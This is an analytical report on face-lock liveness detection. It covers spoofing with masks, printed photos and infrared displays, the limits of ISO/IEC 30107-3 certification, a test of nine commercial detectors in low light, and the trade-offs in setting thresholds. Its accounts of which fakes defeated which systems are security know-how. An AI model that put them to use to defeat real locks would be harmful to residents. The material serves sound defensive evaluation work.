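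A second lamp makes it harder to fool a lock with a recorded video. Software trained on pictures lit from the left or the right identified the side correctly 99.5% of the time. A lock could therefore flash its two lamps in a random order and check that each flash lights the correct side of the face. A video made beforehand would match a sequence of four flashes one time in 16, and a sequence of ten about one time in 1,000. Longer sequences would also reject more live people. If each flash has an independent 0.5% chance of error, a sequence of ten would reject about 5% of them.

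The method as tested does not suit a dark porch. The formula divides by the brightness of the picture taken without the lamp, which is close to zero at night, so camera noise would dominate the result. A lock could compare pictures from two infrared lamps instead, since the reflectance would cancel out in the same way, but the team did not try this. Strong sun is also a problem, because the lamp would have to add 8,000 lux to make a face 20% brighter in 40,000 lux.

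### Masks with the right shape

An accurate mask has the contours of a face, so it defeats checks that measure only depth, and the wearer's eyes can blink behind it. In 2019 the company Kneron tested masks and photographs on systems in public use. Roberts (2019), in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*, reports that high-quality 3D masks fooled AliPay and WeChat payment terminals in Asian shops. A photograph on a phone screen fooled a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. Kneron said it had also entered Chinese railway stations this way.

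The iPhone X is the only system Roberts names that resisted Kneron's attempts. It projects structured light to measure depth, but depth alone probably does not explain the result, because a good mask has nearly the same shape as a face. The phone may also have detected a difference in infrared reflectance, or the mask may have resembled its subject too little for the matcher. Roberts does not give the number of attempts or say which sensors the failed terminals used, so the test is not evidence that one type of sensor is better than another.

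Kneron was developing its own facial recognition and stood to gain from showing weaknesses in other companies' products. Its chief executive, Albert Liu, accused those companies of "taking shortcuts at the expense of security". AliPay, WeChat and Schiphol did not respond to questions. Kneron acknowledged that fraud using the masks was unlikely to become widespread, because they came from specialist makers in Japan. A photograph is therefore a more realistic threat to most front doors.

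To detect a mask, a system needs evidence about the material or the person underneath. Skin reflects several infrared bands differently from silicone or resin, and a mask hides the colour changes that the pulse causes in skin. Di Martino and colleagues suggest combining their lighting check with requests for different facial expressions, which a rigid mask cannot make.

### Time, power, price and darkness

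| What the check uses | Extra parts | Time | Works in darkness | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and screen patterns | None | Milliseconds | Not with a colour camera alone | Fine prints, sharp screens |
| Blinking, requested movement | None | Seconds | Not with a colour camera alone | Videos, cut prints, some masks |
| Parallax from movement | None | About as long as the movement | Not with a colour camera alone | Videos of a turning head, masks |
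| Infrared at one wavelength | Infrared camera and lamp | Milliseconds | Yes | Flat fakes with the right infrared brightness |
| Stereo depth | Second camera | 25 ms to 2.2 s in the 2018 tests | Only with a lamp | Masks, model heads |
| Structured light or time of flight | Projector or special sensor | One or more pictures | Yes | Masks, model heads |
| Two pictures under different light | Controllable lamp | 29 ms plus a second picture | Not as tested | Accurate masks |

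Power is usually a minor obstacle to adding a depth sensor. NXP's kit draws 1.1 milliwatts while it waits, or about 95 joules a day. A depth sensor that used one watt for one second at each of 20 daily openings would add 20 joules. Its energy use would become a burden mainly on a busy street, if passers-by woke the lock hundreds of times a day.

Hu and colleagues expect structured light and stereo cameras to resist their infrared display, but note that both usually need extra hardware. A company selling locks for less than 1,000 yuan has a reason to choose a single infrared camera, which works at night and is relatively cheap, but this setup failed in Windows Hello's default setting.

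Combining checks helps most when they measure different things. Suppose two checks each pass 5% of fakes. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of fakes pass both. If both use similar clues from the same infrared picture, a fake that passes one will probably pass the other, and the combined rate stays near 5%. Each check also rejects some live people, so requiring both turns away more of them.

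### What a certificate covers

Sellers often advertise that a laboratory has tested their liveness detection under ISO/IEC 30107-3. This standard defines the APCER and BPCER and how to test and report them, but sets no pass mark. Laboratories and certification schemes add their own limits and levels, so a claim of compliance means little without the name of the scheme.

The levels generally reflect the money, time and skill needed to make the fakes. The lowest covers cheap fakes such as prints and pictures on screens, while higher levels include better masks. In its first-level tests, iBeta, an American laboratory, has typically made 150 attacks with each of six types of fake. If all 150 attacks of one type fail, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of 2% for that type's success rate. The limit is higher if the laboratory used the same few faces repeatedly. The certificate should also include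 the number of live people the system rejected.

Windows Hello can pass a spoofing test with one setting or type of fake and fail with another. A laboratory that tried SySS's print on a newly enrolled Surface Pro 4, running version 1709 with enhanced anti-spoofing turned on, would have found no weakness, but the same computer accepted the print in its default setting. A test with ordinary prints and screens would not have revealed that an infrared display could defeat the default setting, as one did years later.

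Presentation tests also leave out attacks that bypass the sensor, including the false camera of 2021 and the altered template database, and they do not cover every way to mislead a matcher. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a live person can deliberately make an infrared matcher misidentify them.

*Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that software from Mitek, an identity-verification company, performed well in a benchmark. The Center for Identification Technology Research organised the benchmark with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The result is more credible than a manufacturer's own test because the organisers were independent.

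But a benchmark of images tests only the software, and a door lock also depends on its camera and lamp. If a lock maker used the same software with a cheaper lens or an infrared camera, the pictures could differ greatly from those in the benchmark, and the error rates could rise or fall. The maker would have to repeat the test on the finished lock, with real artefacts and in the light where people will use it.

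## Nine commercial liveness detectors tested in low light

Most liveness tests take place in well-lit rooms, but people also use door access systems after dark. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial liveness detectors in office light and in near darkness. Seven detectors rejected fewer than 3% of live people on every phone in the test in office light, but only one did so in near darkness.

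### What darkness does to a picture

Light reaches a camera as separate photons, and the number that land on a pixel varies at random from one exposure to the next. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

SNR = N / √N = √N

If a pixel collects 10,000 photons in an office at 600 lux, its signal-to-noise ratio is 100. At 6 lux, the same exposure collects 100 photons and the ratio drops to 10. In even weaker light, the ratio falls faster because the camera's electronics add a roughly fixed amount of noise. If that noise is equivalent to 5 photons, a pixel that collects 10 photons has a ratio of 10/√(10 + 5²), or about 1.7, instead of the 3.2 it would have without the electronic noise.

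Cameras compensate for low light by exposing for longer, amplifying the signal or smoothing the picture. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. If a face 150 mm wide spans 450 pixels and the visitor's head drifts sideways at 50 mm a second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs the face by 1.5 pixels, and a tenth of a second blurs it by 15. Making up for all the light lost at 6 lux would take a one-second exposure, which would blur the face by 150 pixels, a third of its width.

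Amplification brightens the picture but also increases the noise. After amplification, a patch of skin might have a brightness of 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, in both the office picture and the one taken at 6 lux. The random variation would be about 1 level in the office picture and 13 levels in the dim one. Pores or printer dots that differ from their surroundings by 5 levels would be visible in the office picture but hidden by the noise in the dim one.

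Smoothing averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging a block of 10 by 10 pixels reduces the noise tenfold but also wipes out any detail smaller than the block. Real cameras smooth more selectively, but they can still remove fine texture along with the noise. A live face may then look as smooth as paper, and a detector that relies on skin texture could reject it.

Low light should affect the matcher less than the liveness detector, because alignment already discards fine detail. Shrinking a face from 448 pixels wide to 112 can average 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise to a quarter. A lock may therefore recognise a resident in dim light but stay locked because the liveness check fails.

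*Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that some methods of brightening pictures with software turn patches white or damage the picture's structure, which can stop a detector from locating a face. The paper's proposed method made more faces detectable in dark pictures. But all the methods did much worse when the detected box had to closely match the face's true position. A misplaced box could spoil the alignment that follows.

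### Darkness, side light and backlight

Even at a well-lit entrance, a lamp to one side may leave half of the visitor's face nearly black, and a bright sky behind the visitor may leave the whole face dark. The 2023 Chinese draft specification for face locks defines side light as the camera, person and lamp forming a right angle, and backlight as the three standing in a straight line. By that definition, the phone and laptop users who typed beside a single lamp, about 90 degrees to one side, were in side light as well as dim light.

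If the background is 50 times as bright as the visitor's face, an exposure that gives the background a brightness of 250 gives the face only about 5. Brightening the face afterwards also brightens its noise, just as at night. A lock can avoid this by exposing for the face and letting the background turn white, since it doesn't need the background.

Daylight can also be too strong for a reader designed for indoor use. Nídlová and Hart (2014), in *The impact of light conditions on identifying facial features*, tested two office readers specified for 0 to 800 lux. The readers were also described as suitable for outdoor use in their specifications. Nídlová and Hart call this claim false because even an overcast winter sky provides 3,000 lux and a sunny summer sky up to 100,000. A 100-watt bulb two metres away provides about 35 lux.

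### How the nine detectors performed

Howard and colleagues ran their test in September 2024 for the US Department of Homeland Security. For the lighting comparison, about half of the 634 paid volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, at 600 to 650 lux and at 0 to 20 lux. A staff member guided them, checked the pictures and asked for retakes if necessary.

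The nine detectors came from different companies, and all but one were in commercial use. All were passive, meaning they did not ask people to make any movements. The companies had configured them to reject about 1% of live people. If a detector gave no answer, the team counted that as a rejection.

To meet the benchmark, a detector needed a BPCER below 3% on all three phones. This is a sensible rule for an online service, which cannot choose its customers' phones. In low light, system D rejected 1% of people on two phones and 7% on the third, so its average of 3% understates its error rate there.

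| System | Office light, worst phone | Low light, iPhone | Low light, Pixel | Low light, Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| B | 44% | 29% | 31% | 16% |
| C | 0% | 66% | 38% | 4% |
| D | 0% | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| F | 5% | 48% | 26% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| I | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% |

System C rejected almost nobody in office light but two thirds of people in low light on the iPhone. System G rejected 2% of people or fewer throughout and was the only one to meet the benchmark in low light. System B did better on its worst phone in low light than in office light, but it rejected so many people in both that it would be unusable.

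The failures depended on the combination of phone and detector. System C did worst on the iPhone, system D on the Samsung and system I on the Pixel. All nine detectors were given the same pictures from each phone, and systems D, G and I accepted about 99% of the people in the iPhone pictures. Noise had therefore not made those pictures useless, unless these three detectors were also accepting fakes, which the test did not measure. System C may have been trained on too few dim pictures. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey chapter, warns that a detector trained in normal light may do poorly in low light because the pictures differ so much from its training pictures.

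Every lock of one model has the same camera, so a lock maker needs a detector to work with only that camera. Six of the nine detectors would have met the benchmark in low light if each had needed to work only on its best phone. A maker can test several detectors with the lock's own camera and choose one that suits it, but cannot rely on a detector's results with another camera, however good they were.

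### What a fourfold rise in odds means

To summarise the 27 combinations of detector and phone, Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model. It works with odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error:

odds = p / (1 − p)

For a typical detector in office light, the model gives odds of e^(−4.27), or 0.0140, which correspond to a BPCER of 1.4%. Low light multiplies the odds by e^1.40, or about 4.06:

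0.0140 × 4.06 ≈ 0.0567, so p = 0.0567 / 1.0567 ≈ 5.4%

A typical detector would therefore reject a live person about once in 19 attempts instead of once in 71. Multiplying the odds of an error by four nearly quadruples the error rate when errors are rare, but raises it proportionally less when they are common. A detector that already rejected 44% of people would reject about 76%.

The model gives each detector and phone its own starting level but applies the same low-light multiplier to all of them. The actual effects varied enormously: on the iPhone, system C's odds rose at least several hundredfold, while system B's fell. The overall rise is highly significant in the model, but a multiplier of four is not a reliable prediction for a tenth detector. The model also does not account for the same volunteers appearing in the results for every phone and detector.

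In a third part of the test, volunteers took selfies in good light without help from staff, using an app that decided when to take the picture. This may be closer to how a door works, since visitors there get no help either. Only four of the nine detectors met the benchmark, and in the model, the odds of rejecting a genuine user about doubled. The team did not test automatic capture in low light, but if the two effects simply multiply, the odds become 0.0140 × 4.06 × 2.01 ≈ 0.114, or a BPCER of about 10%.

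This test differs from door access in other ways. Each attempt used a single selfie, whereas a lock can examine a series of pictures and wait for a good one. Phones have large colour cameras and elaborate software for dim scenes, while many locks use infrared. The range from 0 to 20 lux also covers very different conditions, since a colour camera can still take a recognisable picture at 20 lux but records only noise at 0.

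### A low rejection rate can hide a weak check

Howard and colleagues measured only how often the detectors rejected live people. A detector that accepted every picture would have had a perfect score, so system G's result does not prove that it can reject a printed photograph, in the dark or in daylight.

Other US government tests show how much the two abilities can differ. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system accepted 88% of prints and pictures on screens, while the median system accepted 2%. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, two passive detectors in that test stopped every attack. ID R&D's detector missed the limit for live people only on the iPhone, while the other missed it on all three phones.

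A later test produced an even wider gap. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of 12 passive detectors met the requirement for accepting live people, but only one met the requirement for rejecting attacks. That detector, made by Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of live people and accepted 1.7% of attacks.

### Photographs in low light

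Darkness does little to stop the matcher from accepting a photograph. Ramoly, Komaty and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel and Responsible Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, recorded prints of 70 people with five phones and compared them with the people's enrolled faces. At a threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, a widely used matcher gave these results:

| Print | Accepted in normal light | Accepted in low light |
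|---|---|---|
| Inkjet on matt paper | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Laser on glossy paper | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The liveness check therefore has to stop nearly all the prints by itself, when its pictures are worst. Ramoly and colleagues also tested a liveness detector, but they do not separate its results by lighting. It accepted 11.8% of the prints when they trained it on other people from the same collection, and 64.8% when they trained it on a different collection. This large difference supports the explanation that system C was trained on too few dim pictures.

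*Development of a Fuzzy Expert System based Liveliness Detection Scheme* (Singh, Joshi and Nandi, 2014) describes an early test of a detector that looks for eye and mouth movement and examines skin texture. In bad light, the detector rejected 28% of live people but accepted no photographs. It often could not find the eyes or mouth, so it had no movement to count as a sign of life.

A check that requires signs of life tends to fail this way, rejecting both residents and photographs. A check that looks for signs of a fake, such as printer dots, may instead let both in, since noise and smoothing can hide those signs. The 2014 result is weak evidence about current products, because the method is old and the paper prints showed only 25 people. Even with no successes among 25 prints, the true success rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

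### Door readers with infrared lamps

Published tests of door readers give mixed results, although an infrared lamp should remove the problem. Hartová, Hart and Prikner (2018), in *Influence of face lighting on the reliability of biometric facial readers*, tested four readers sold in the Czech Republic at seven light levels from 0 to 1,700 lux. Thirty people made 20 attempts each at every level. *Spolehlivost biometrických systémů pro identifikaci na základě obličeje* (Fiala, 2017), a Czech master's thesis on the same four models, describes their near-infrared cameras and lamps. The readers' makers specified operation from 0 lux upwards.

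Despite those specifications, the readers refused more people at 45 lux and below than in moderate light. Hartová, Hart and Prikner call the built-in lamps inadequate. Refusals also increased in very bright light, and some rates reached about 30%. All the readers worked best at around 400 lux. When the team added a panel of 270 white LEDs, errors fell by about half on average.

False acceptances also increased at both ends of the range, although poor images usually make readers reject people. The paper does not explain how the team tested impostors, but it mentions that readers confused one user with another. Some of the false acceptances may have been enrolled people admitted under the wrong name. The readers predate current neural-network matchers, and the team did not test them against photographs.

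A more recent but much less formal test comes from The Smart Home Hookup's *Ultimate Smart Lock Review 2026* (2026). The reviewer tried five infrared face locks in complete darkness:

| Lock | Price | Method of measuring depth | Result in darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockin Veno Solar | $135 | Structured light | Opened as the reviewer approached |
| Lockly Visage Zeno | $349 | Two cameras | Opened as the reviewer approached |
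| DESLOC V150 Plus | $259 | Two cameras | Opened after a touch to wake it |
| SwitchBot Vision Pro | $159 | Structured light | Did not open |
| MYPIN Tuya | $89 | Two cameras | Did not open |

With each method, one lock opened at once and another did not open at all, so the type of sensor does not explain the results. Darkness may not explain the two failures either, because the SwitchBot and the MYPIN also failed in a separate speed test. The DESLOC had trouble waking up, not recognising a face. The review covers one person's face, gives no count of attempts in the dark and does not include photographs, but it still shows that a lock can recognise its user in complete darkness.

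A weak infrared lamp produces a noisy picture, just as weak visible light does. Fiala points out that makers state a lamp's range for a particular camera setting and surroundings, and that the lamp must cover the same angle as the camera. A lens designed for visible light may also be out of focus in infrared. These design differences may explain why two locks with the same type of sensor perform so differently.

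### Refusing residents or admitting photographs

When dim light makes live faces and prints harder to tell apart, no liveness threshold keeps both error rates low. Suppose live faces have a mean liveness score of 0.80 by day and 0.65 at night, and prints have a mean of 0.40 by day and 0.45 at night. All the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. These invented values give the following rates for a single picture:

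| Liveness threshold | Residents refused by day | Prints accepted by day | Residents refused at night | Prints accepted at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 at all times | 2% | 2% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.45 at all times | under 0.1% | 31% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.60 by day, 0.45 at night | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50% |

With the strict threshold, a household whose four members each come home once a day after dark would have about nine refusals a week. With the lower threshold it would have fewer than one, but half of all printed photographs would pass the liveness check at night. Using the lower threshold only after sunset would protect the door by day, but an intruder could still wait until dark to try a photograph.

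Owners, like makers who compete on speed, have a reason to choose the lower threshold. Howard and colleagues warn that operators may feel pressure to relax liveness detection this way, and that this can weaken it in good light too. In the second row of the table, for example, the share of prints accepted by day rises from 2% to 31%.

Installation instructions can encourage the same choice. A door-terminal manual reproduced on Manuals.online lists lowering the threshold "according to usage" among its remedies for poor lighting. The list does not specify whether this means the matching or the liveness threshold. The other remedies listed are safer. They are installing the terminal away from strong light and enrolling people with the terminal itself in the place where they will use it.

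### Adding light

More light makes live faces easier to distinguish from prints, so it can reduce both kinds of error at once. Raising the light on the face from 6 to 100 lux improves the signal-to-noise ratio about fourfold if photon noise dominates. In Nídlová and Hart's test, an extra LED raised the share of attempts that succeeded within a minute from 52% to 91% on one reader and from 57% to 86% on the other.

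The lamp has to light the visitor's face from the front. A hall light shining through a glass door behind the visitor makes the face harder to detect. The light from a small lamp also falls with the square of the distance. The terminal described in the manual on Manuals.online needs at least 30 lux on the face, and in total darkness its own lamp provides about 100 lux at half a metre. At one metre that would drop to about 25 lux, below the terminal's minimum.

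A lamp of this kind needs little power. With a moderately narrow beam, it needs 25 lumens to provide 100 lux at half a metre, and an ordinary LED can produce that from a quarter of a watt. Running it for two seconds at each of 20 daily openings would use 10 joules, about a tenth of what NXP's kit uses in a day on standby. The main objections are that the light causes glare and draws attention to the door. A porch lamp that brightens gradually as somebody approaches would reduce the glare.

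Light from the lock can also help expose a fake. *Face spoof detection using light reflection in moderate to low lighting* (Mhou, Van Der Haar and Leung, 2017) proposes detecting fakes from the way different materials reflect light. The entry cameras described in Cognitec's *Presentation Attack Detection* need their own lighting to detect attacks, and strong surrounding light can impair detection, so these cameras may detect attacks less reliably on a sunny afternoon than on a dark night.

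### Infrared and a second credential

Infrared is the better choice where a visible lamp would be a nuisance, and the 2026 review suggests that a good infrared lock can admit its user in total darkness. Its resistance to photographs needs a separate test at night, because a lock that combines colour and infrared images by day may have only the infrared image after dark. Windows Hello's default setting also used only infrared images.

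The dark setting in the Chinese draft specification would suit this test, because the laboratory uses it for both live faces and fakes. Some of the live testers wear hats, scarves or wigs, as people might on a winter evening. If a maker published separate error rates for live faces and fakes in that setting, buyers could see whether the lock had become more reliable at night by accepting more fakes.

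A code or card needs no light on the face. The draft requires locks to offer a mode that combines face recognition with another method, and the lock in the Philips leaflet has such a mode, which requires any two of face, fingerprint, code and card. This protects against photographs, but a resident whom the liveness check rejects must use two methods other than the face.

The owner could instead keep the strict liveness threshold and let people type a code when the face check fails. In the invented example, residents would need the code for 31% of entries after dark, and a printed photograph would still pass the liveness check only 7% of the time. However, anyone who learned the code could enter without passing the face check.

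An owner could also lower the liveness threshold at night and require the code every time. Half of the printed photographs would pass, but an intruder allowed three guesses at a random four-digit code would get in only about once in 6,700 attempts. Residents would have to type the code every evening after dark, which takes away most of the convenience of a face lock. This suits an office that is nearly empty at night better than a family home.

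A phone can replace typing a code. Two locks in the 2026 review used ultra-wideband, a short-range radio that measures the phone's position, and they opened almost instantly regardless of light. But people often buy a face lock to avoid carrying anything, and a child coming home on a winter afternoon may have no phone and may not reliably remember a code. For that household, a well-placed lamp is a better first fix than a lower threshold.
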